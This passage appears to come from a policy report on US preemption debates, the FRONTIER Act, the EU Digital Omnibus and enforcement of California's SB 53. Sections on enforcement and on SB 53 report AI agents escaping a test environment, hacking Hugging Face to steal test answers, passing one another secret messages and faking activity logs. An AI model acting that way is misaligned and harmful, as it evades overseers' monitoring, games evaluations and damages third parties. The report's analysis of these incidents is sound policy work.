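The draft was close to a deal that Anton Leicht had recommended to safety advocates in 2025, in which they would accept preemption of state laws in exchange for national frontier rules. Most groups that responded rejected the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but complained that state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection.

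These groups care about catastrophic risk, but they opposed the most ambitious federal bill on it partly to defend harm-based rules. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, also written for Carson's group, MacKenzie listed artists, civil rights enforcement and children online as the interests at stake. Leicht had feared that such alliances would hurt safety advocates by tying them to an unpopular cause. Here the causes were popular, but loyalty to them, along with doubts about giving up state power, led the groups to oppose a federal frontier law.

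Bullock reached a similar verdict for a different reason. He thought the draft had the best frontier safety framework yet proposed but should not pass as written. State laws have been far easier to enact than federal ones, so a freeze could lock in rules designed for the models of 2026. He said most safety advocates would support, or at least tolerate, a bill that overrode only state laws on the same subject as the new federal duties.

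Democrats on a House AI commission said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime", and Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly. The main complaints about the draft therefore had little to do with Colorado.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier part of the draft after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The new preemption clause is close to what Bullock had asked for. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause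 targets. The clause would not affect laws that protect minors, rules for deployers and users, or laws that apply to everyone.

The leading preemption bill in Congress would override the state laws that have caused the least trouble and spare most of the ones that businesses complained about, which is strange if backlash against harm-based rules drives federal preemption. A restaurant or bank that opposed Colorado's original act would gain almost nothing from the bill. The sponsors still argue that state laws conflict, though the discrimination laws that made this argument persuasive are gone. In announcing the bill, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised a national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", even though the three state frontier laws have nearly identical transparency rules.

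For catastrophic-risk rules as a whole, the bill would be a large gain in substance. It has three tiers, each with more duties than the one below:

- Any company above SB 53's computing threshold must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. (The spending counts over three years.) This would catch a well-funded laboratory with too little revenue for SB 53's main duties.
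- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must hire a licensed private body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law grants a similar power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals only on new findings. A company that violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and people who deliberately did so could face up to ten years in prison, according to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would rule out improvised measures like the government's June export directive against Anthropic.

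The narrower bill won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, but not Americans for Responsible Innovation, which warned that poor drafting could still let courts strike down laws protecting patients and consumers. Americans for Responsible Innovation also pointed out that the preemption no longer expired after three years, and that states would lose their powers immediately while the market for private assessors would take years to develop.

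The timing is a problem. The government would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first suitable assessor to hire one. If officials took the full 180 days, a company could wait at least a year and a half before hiring an assessor, and during that time no new state law could require it to accept an outside review.

### Congress and the president in December 2026

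Congress had passed no preemption law by early December. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of the last status update on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, in the autumn, and it will expire with this Congress in early January. Members of Congress disagreed widely on what to override. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would preempt any state law that conflicts with its long list of rules. The Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy proposed to repeal Trump's December 2025 order, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy.

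Trump's formal position had changed little since the order. In the framework it sent to Congress on March 20, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preemption of state laws that "impose undue burdens", without limiting the request to one kind of rule. Trump's position on frontier models had changed more, with the June order on voluntary testing and the September accord with six AI companies. So he was willing to act on catastrophic risk as long as the federal government did it and developers agreed. A state frontier law meets neither condition, no matter how narrow it is or how popular the state's discrimination rules are.

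The November elections weakened the case for broad preemption. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. Trahan had already begun to revise the FRONTIER Act. In a new summary published on November 19, her office calls for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does.

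For frontier laws, that change could matter more than anything in the executive order. Massachusetts legislators could go ahead with their plan for outside evaluations every few months if it were judged more protective than the federal scheme, though Broadband Breakfast points out that it isn't clear who would judge. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and a floor would allow the variation between states that his order was meant to end.

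## What the EU delayed and what it kept

Opponents of AI rules in the United States usually have to defeat state laws one at a time or persuade Congress to override them. The EU put its harm-based and catastrophic-risk rules in one law, the AI Act, so a single amendment could have suspended both. Some campaigners for a delay asked for both to be suspended. If backlash spreads easily from one kind of rule to the other, it should have done so here.

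### The AI Liability Directive

The retreat began outside the AI Act in February 2025, when the European Commission announced plans to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text and formally dropped the proposal in October 2025.

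The withdrawal mattered for both kinds of risk, but victims of discrimination lost more from it. A 2024 study for the European Parliament had recommended extending the withdrawn directive to general-purpose models, so it could have been used to hold their developers liable. But people injured by a faulty AI product can still use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. That directive compensates people for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for a job or loan they lost to a biased system.

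### Who asked for a pause, and from what

The campaign against the AI Act itself grew in June 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were still more than a year away, but the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin in August, and the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with them, was late.

| When | Who | Request | High-risk duties? | General-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
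| June 2025 | Ulf Kristersson, prime minister of Sweden | A pause, because common standards were missing | Yes | Not singled out |
| June 2025 | CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies including Google and Meta | A pause in applying the Act | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | Heads of more than 40 European companies | A two-year pause | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | Mario Draghi, author of a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness | A pause of no fixed length | Yes | No |
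| November 2025 | The French and German governments | A one-year delay | Yes | No |

The July open letter is the best European evidence for the spillover claim. Mistral, a French company that trains large models, signed it, but most of the other signatories, such as Airbus and BNP Paribas, mainly use AI. They still asked the Commission to suspend the duties on general-purpose models as well as those on high-risk systems. Similarly, American meatpackers had supported a moratorium a month earlier that would have blocked state frontier laws.

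The Commission refused. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the next day that there would be "no stop the clock". The Commission published the code of practice on July 10, and the model duties began on schedule on August 2.

After that, the most prominent demands were narrower. Draghi said in September that the code, which most major developers had signed, had helped clarify companies' responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". France and Germany also limited their request to high-risk systems. One likely reason is that developers now had a workable way to comply, so politicians who wanted to help European industry had little to gain by reopening the model rules.

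### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators made these the fixed start dates instead. According to Mondaq, observers had expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over how the Act should treat products already under EU safety laws delayed it.

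The final text made these main changes:

| Part of the AI Act | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | Start moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Start moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Moved mostly to the EU's machinery law, which must offer a similar level of protection |
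| Training staff to understand AI | Companies must support it but need not ensure a set level |
| Banned practices | Two new bans from December 2, 2026 |
| Labels that let software detect AI-generated content | Four extra months for systems already on sale |
| The Commission's AI Office | More systems to supervise and stronger powers over them |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | No change to the threshold or the duties |

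The delay will also permanently exempt some high-risk systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that a single unit is enough to qualify. A company that sells one copy of a résumé-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. The delay gives developers 16 more months to launch hiring and lending tools that will be exempt. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

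Legislators also created a category of "small mid-cap" companies, with fewer than 750 employees, that can use simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

However, the Omnibus made some harm-based rules stricter. It added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer can violate these bans without intending its system for that purpose, if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

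The AI Office also gained more work on present harms. It now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would enforce the rules on it, but Dutch authorities would usually be responsible if a Dutch company built the same tool on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

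### What happened to the duties on the most capable models

The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and the duties that come with it.

In the chapter on general-purpose models, legislators changed only one paragraph, on codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. It now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council considered formal approval unnecessary because the codes have "limited legal effect". Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

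CCIA Europe had wanted a larger change. It asked the EU to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as posing systemic risk. One reasonable argument for this is that developers use more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models well behind the frontier. But developers also learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a higher threshold could miss dangerous models. Raising it to 10^26, California's figure, would have removed the automatic presumption of systemic risk for models trained with one to ten times the current threshold.

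CCIA may still get the threshold changed without another amending law. The Omnibus kept the Commission's power under the AI Act to change it through a *delegated act*. The Commission writes such an act itself, and it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

### Who signed the code's safety chapter

The code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, evaluate their models, and follow set procedures for security and incident reports. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

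When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole code. Many were too small to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter mattered mainly for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, objecting that it went beyond the Act.

Nearly all the leading Western developers had accepted the safety chapter before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so weakening the model duties would have relieved them of work they had largely agreed to do. xAI's choice is especially informative because it accepted the safety rules but rejected the copyright ones. If the spillover claim were right, we would expect a company hostile to part of a code to reject all of it.

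### Why the model duties survived

Timing may be one reason legislators kept the model duties, which had applied since August 2025, too long for their start to be simply postponed. Legislators could still have used the Omnibus to delay enforcement for another year, because the Commission's power to enforce the duties had not yet begun. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before that power took effect. Legislators did grant extra time for labeling AI-generated content, so they were willing to make late changes when they saw a reason to.

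Readiness is a better explanation. Legislators had blamed the high-risk delay on late standards and late national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their contact point for supervision would be, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The rules for general-purpose models didn't depend on national authorities, because the Commission alone enforces them, and developers of those models already had a code to follow.

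Politicians who already wanted to relax the rules may also have used the late standards as a convenient reason. The Commission could have filled the gap with temporary specifications. Still, the difference in readiness explains why the same legislators delayed one part of the Act and kept the other, while a general dislike of AI regulation does not.

The small number of companies involved probably also helped. High-risk duties can affect any bank, employer or public authority in the EU that uses certain kinds of AI. When the Commission began enforcing the general-purpose rules, it contacted just over 30 companies and asked a smaller group about systemic risk. The same difference in cost made SB 53 easier to pass in California than a law on employers.

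Most developers of systemic-risk models are also American, so European leaders worried about competitiveness had few local companies to protect. Germany's industrial firms stood to gain much more from a delay to the high-risk rules. But the US government had urged the Commission to reject the draft code in spring 2025, and the Commission could have weakened the model duties as a concession to Washington. European indifference to American developers' costs therefore explains only part of the outcome.

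The Commission left the main model duties untouched in its November 2025 proposal, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so fear of new models came too late to be the original reason for sparing them. The announcement may have discouraged later attempts to weaken the rules. Before August, the Commission could not force a developer to give it access to a model, so European officials had a practical reason to want its enforcement powers to begin on time. A spokesman said that once those powers began, the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

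*Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argued that Europe mostly had the laws it needed to deal with models like Anthropic's Mythos but lacked the means to enforce them. The EU's cybersecurity agency had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to test for itself how well models can carry out cyberattacks, instead of relying on developers' reports.

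Most of these explanations concern the practical state of each set of rules and who has to follow them, as the separate-causes view predicts. The spillover claim fits the evidence poorly, because business leaders asked for a delay to both sets of rules and got it for only one. Defenders of the spillover claim can reply that EU laws are unusually hard to undo. Parliament and the Council normally can't amend a law until the Commission proposes a change, so a rule may survive after it loses support. The EU case is therefore good evidence that a frontier rule already in force can outlast a backlash, but weaker evidence about whether legislators would pass a new rule during one.

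### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the surviving duties by demanding documents and evaluating models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

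The staff is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office adequate resources but does not set a budget or staff number.

The AI Office faced a difficult case almost immediately. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through Parliament, called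 on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions were unrelated to catastrophic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

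A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate the model or order specific changes. At a press briefing on September 11, Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't escape.

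The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption could put the tests beyond the Act's scope. The Commission could answer that the developers also had models on the European market, and that an escape during a test reveals weaknesses in how they manage those models' risks. If the lawyers are right, the surviving rules do not cover the stage where a loss of control is likely to happen first.

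In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterward. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

By early December there was no sign of a fine, a recall or a formal finding that a developer had broken the model rules. That is not surprising after four months, since investigators normally gather evidence before they impose penalties. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics were already faulting the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October. In November several safety groups wrote to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement, with evaluations and fines if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers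 report about their computing power and test results.

### Further simplification, but no new frontier rule

The Commission has more simplification to do, mostly of the high-risk rules. By August 2, 2027, it must identify products for which other EU safety laws already give equal or better protection, and limit the AI Act's duties for those products. (Orrick gives the deadline as 2028, but the official text has 2027.) The Commission is also running a "digital fitness check", a broad review of how EU technology laws work together, which could lead to more proposals.

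Officials are still preparing for the high-risk rules to take effect. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must complete from December 2027, and it is taking comments until January 15, 2027. This suggests the Commission hasn't given up on the rules, though another delay is possible, particularly if the standards are late again.

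The EU has not adopted a new catastrophic-risk rule in place of the duties it postponed. Legislators wrote the AI Act's duties for AI models before the backlash and finished the Act in 2024, so those duties can't be a response to the delay. The new prohibitions they added in the Omnibus cover sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. American states made similar choices in 2026, when they passed far more laws on chatbots and children than on frontier models.

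A weaker form of the substitution claim is that the Commission may have enforced the model rules more visibly because it had just postponed others and wanted to show that the AI Act still mattered. In September Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", but he was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, and the incidents alone gave the Commission enough reason to act.

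The EU has also supported a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen has raised international safety rules at the G7 and the United Nations. The Commission hopes the Democratic victory in the US midterm elections will make an agreement easier to reach. So far, these efforts have placed no new duties on developers.

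## Whether the laws that passed do much about catastrophic risk

If lawmakers pass frontier laws in place of harm-based rules, people worried about catastrophic risk gain only as much as those laws reduce it. A law that makes companies describe what they already do might reduce the risk very little, and could even do harm if politicians use it as a reason not to pass stronger rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a cyberattack by OpenAI's models that summer was its first test.

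### What lawmakers took out of the frontier bills

Frontier bills tend to lose their most controversial parts on the way to becoming law, according to CSIS. The table shows the main losses.

| Provision | Bills that had it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | In none of the three enacted laws |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | SB 1047; earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Optional in California and New York, required in Illinois |
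| Ban on releasing a model that poses too much risk | An earlier version of the RAISE Act | Removed |
| Duties for companies that supply computing power | SB 1047 | In none of the three enacted laws |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 1047 | SB 53 protects only certain safety staff; the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section |
| A route for the attorney general to propose rules for dangerous smaller developers | An earlier version of SB 53 | Removed |

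Last-minute amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The most important loss is the duty to behave carefully. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, and the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Either bill would have let a state sue a developer for carelessness, whereas a developer can meet SB 53's central requirement by publishing a weak framework and following it.

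Americans for Responsible Innovation described gaps in SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovered in a model already in use. A company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. The group wanted to stop Congress from adopting SB 53 as the national standard, so it had a reason to emphasize the gaps. To deter a large company from publishing a framework that admits to doing almost nothing, the law relies mostly on the embarrassment this would cause.

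Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release shows why the lack of a ban on risky releases matters. CSIS pointed out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold the model, and that another company might have released a similar one for commercial reasons.

After California enacted SB 53, the law became a benchmark for other bills. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved closer to SB 53. For about nine months, SB 53 appeared to be the upper limit on how strict such state laws would be.

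Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. The auditors must write a report and identify any failure to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this liability could deter the independent researchers who do much of this work, leaving developers with few auditors to choose from.

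Audits address one complaint about SB 53, that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, audits do less to address the other complaint, that the promises can be weak. Still, the Illinois audits are the clearest sign that frontier laws can get stricter over time. The Massachusetts Senate has since voted for outside evaluations every few months.

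### Is an imperfect law better than waiting?

In June 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Governor Hochul's decision, University of Houston law professor Peter Salib argued for accepting imperfect laws. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), he was puzzled by writers who agreed that catastrophic AI risk needed targeted rules but opposed each bill that contained some. He shared their doubts about most AI regulation and called the average AI bill "horrible".

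One of these writers was Kevin Frazier, who had attacked the RAISE Act in Lawfare. Frazier raised four objections:

- the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones;
- the attorney general had limited resources and might use them badly;
- terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous;
- there might not be enough independent auditors to check compliance.

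Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had said similar things about SB 1047. They also worried that the bill might burden smaller open-source developers more than large companies with closed models. All three writers wanted Congress to override state laws and set one federal standard.

Salib replied that most of these objections would apply to any law, because every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He thinks critics should reject a bill for these reasons only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to pass it.

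He also made three specific points. First, the bills already dealt with much of what the critics feared. They covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, barred private lawsuits, and let each company choose its own safeguards. Second, one state law cannot create a patchwork. Other states might copy it, and if they passed conflicting laws instead, Congress could still step in. Third, the Trump administration was openly hostile to safety regulation, so overriding state laws would probably leave the country with no law on catastrophic AI risk for years.

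Events since then mostly support Ball. Illinois and New York did borrow from California, and Congress had still not passed a frontier law eighteen months later. The FRONTIER Act is more ambitious than he had reason to expect, but it is only a bill. Ball has also become more involved with the enacted laws. He served on the advisory group for a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, and has since joined OpenAI.

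However, New York did not enact the bill Salib defended. He liked the RAISE Act partly because it required companies to act reasonably, and the final version relies on disclosure instead. By his argument, the weaker law is still better than none, provided it doesn't prevent a better one. Frazier's point about auditors matters more now, because Illinois will need enough of them by 2028.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrower version on its merits, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiments and lets lawmakers base later rules on demonstrated risks. That argument depends on whether the law reveals those risks.

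### Frameworks and incident reports in the first year

Most large developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law's effect is better judged by the quality of the frameworks than by their number. CSIS cites a review in which SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, judged every company "weak to very weak" and gave the best one 34 percent. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. These ratings describe the practices that California wrote into law. To measure the law's effect, someone would have to repeat the ratings after a few years and work out which improvements companies would have made anyway.

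Incident reports are even harder to assess because the public can't see them, even through a records request (CalMatters 2025). The Office of Emergency Services shares them with the governor and legislators, sometimes with redactions. According to the Reason Foundation, the office will begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports companies have filed, if any.

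Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which reviewed SB 53. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

It's also uncertain which developers the law covers. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had publicly estimated that only three models were above SB 53's computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the true number could be higher.

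### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

The hearing concerned an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. During an internal cybersecurity test, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. They also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR.

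Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, even though it looks like the sort of event that frontier laws are meant to cover.

The law's definitions explain most of this. The attack injured nobody, and reportable incidents all involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, except when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

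Snow's conclusion about the deception rule seems debatable. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke agents into faking their logs, so the rule's exception for tests built to provoke deception may not apply. The state could still say that the episode didn't show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk for the rule to cover it. Either way, the agency that receives the reports read the law narrowly. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

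Large developers regularly send the state summaries of risk from internal use. These summaries are also private, and each company writes them from its own assessments, so the state won't learn from them about a danger the company has missed.

The public learned about the attack mainly from OpenAI's disclosures and from investigators the company chose to let in. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A mandatory audit could reduce OpenAI's power to set such terms.

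Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored it, said the state could by now have been setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto had set state AI policy back about two years. Wiener and Calvin have an obvious interest in saying that SB 1047 would have done better, and nobody can know whether an audit would have found the flaw in the test environment. But the bill would have required an annual audit and reasonable care, and the attack raises questions about both. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

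### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit is the most serious enforcement action by a state with a frontier law, but it appears to rest on much older laws.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The introduction does not mention SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the same two grounds. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still come up in the case.

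Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. SB 53 addresses similar conduct by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But to use SB 53, Bonta would probably have to connect OpenAI's conduct to a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under the older laws, he can focus on what OpenAI told people and on the danger to anyone with a computer on the internet.

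The older laws may bring in little money. Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and, more importantly, to change them.

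OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's claims are true.

The case suggests that SB 53's reports had not given the state the information it needed. Bonta had to issue a subpoena in September to investigate, and he complains that OpenAI answered with little beyond public information and redacted messages. By early December, there was no sign of a penalty under SB 53 itself. The New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record because they don't take effect until 2027.

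### The charge that safety talk holds off regulation

Some critics think the language of AI safety helps companies avoid binding rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, argues that worries about existential risk often drew attention away from present harms in policy debates. It also objects that most work done in the name of safety was voluntary and led by industry, so governments came to depend on the companies they might have regulated.

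Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't answer this charge, because they studied the public and AI Now is more concerned with officials. But AI Now's own history complicates the charge, because much of the industry fought SB 1047. Even if companies like talk about catastrophic risk, they don't necessarily like every law about it.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies' voluntary safety promises can work against regulation. It compares this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire from spreading. A company promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and presents the tests as rigorous enough to support this promise. When legislators propose a binding rule, the company says that the science of testing is still too young. Governments and universities then work on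 improving the tests, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible.

Yew and Judge's examples include Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere, and a practice can protect people while also helping a company avoid stricter rules.

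Yew and Judge wrote about company practices, and the frontier laws fit their account only in part. SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into one that the attorney general can enforce, which a company trying to avoid all regulation would not want, though the company still writes the promise. Drawing on earlier work, Yew and Judge say that if companies must have rules, they prefer technical requirements that don't cut much into profits. SB 53 fits that description well, because leading developers could meet it largely by continuing what they were doing.

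California and Illinois each have both a frontier law and rules on automated decisions in employment, which suggests that frontier laws are not mainly a way to hold off rules on present harms. The criticism is more convincing when applied to stricter catastrophic-risk rules, which a mild frontier law could make seem unnecessary.

### Does a cheap law use up the appetite for a stronger one?

Research on climate policy offers a possible parallel. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) tested whether an easy policy weakens support for a costly one. The easy policy was a *nudge*, which changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or adding much cost. This one enrolled households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. The costly policy was a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more, but people would have to pay it.

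Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, participants supported the carbon tax less when the nudge was also available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, though participants still liked the nudge.

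A frontier transparency law is cheap and popular like the nudge, but the comparison is otherwise loose. A carbon tax costs voters money, whereas a mandatory audit costs a few rich companies money, so voters have less reason to look for a cheaper substitute. The participants were also judging proposals, while Californians have lived under SB 53 for a year and seen how it performed. Public support does not determine what happens to frontier bills either, since governors and developers have weakened several that polled well or passed easily.

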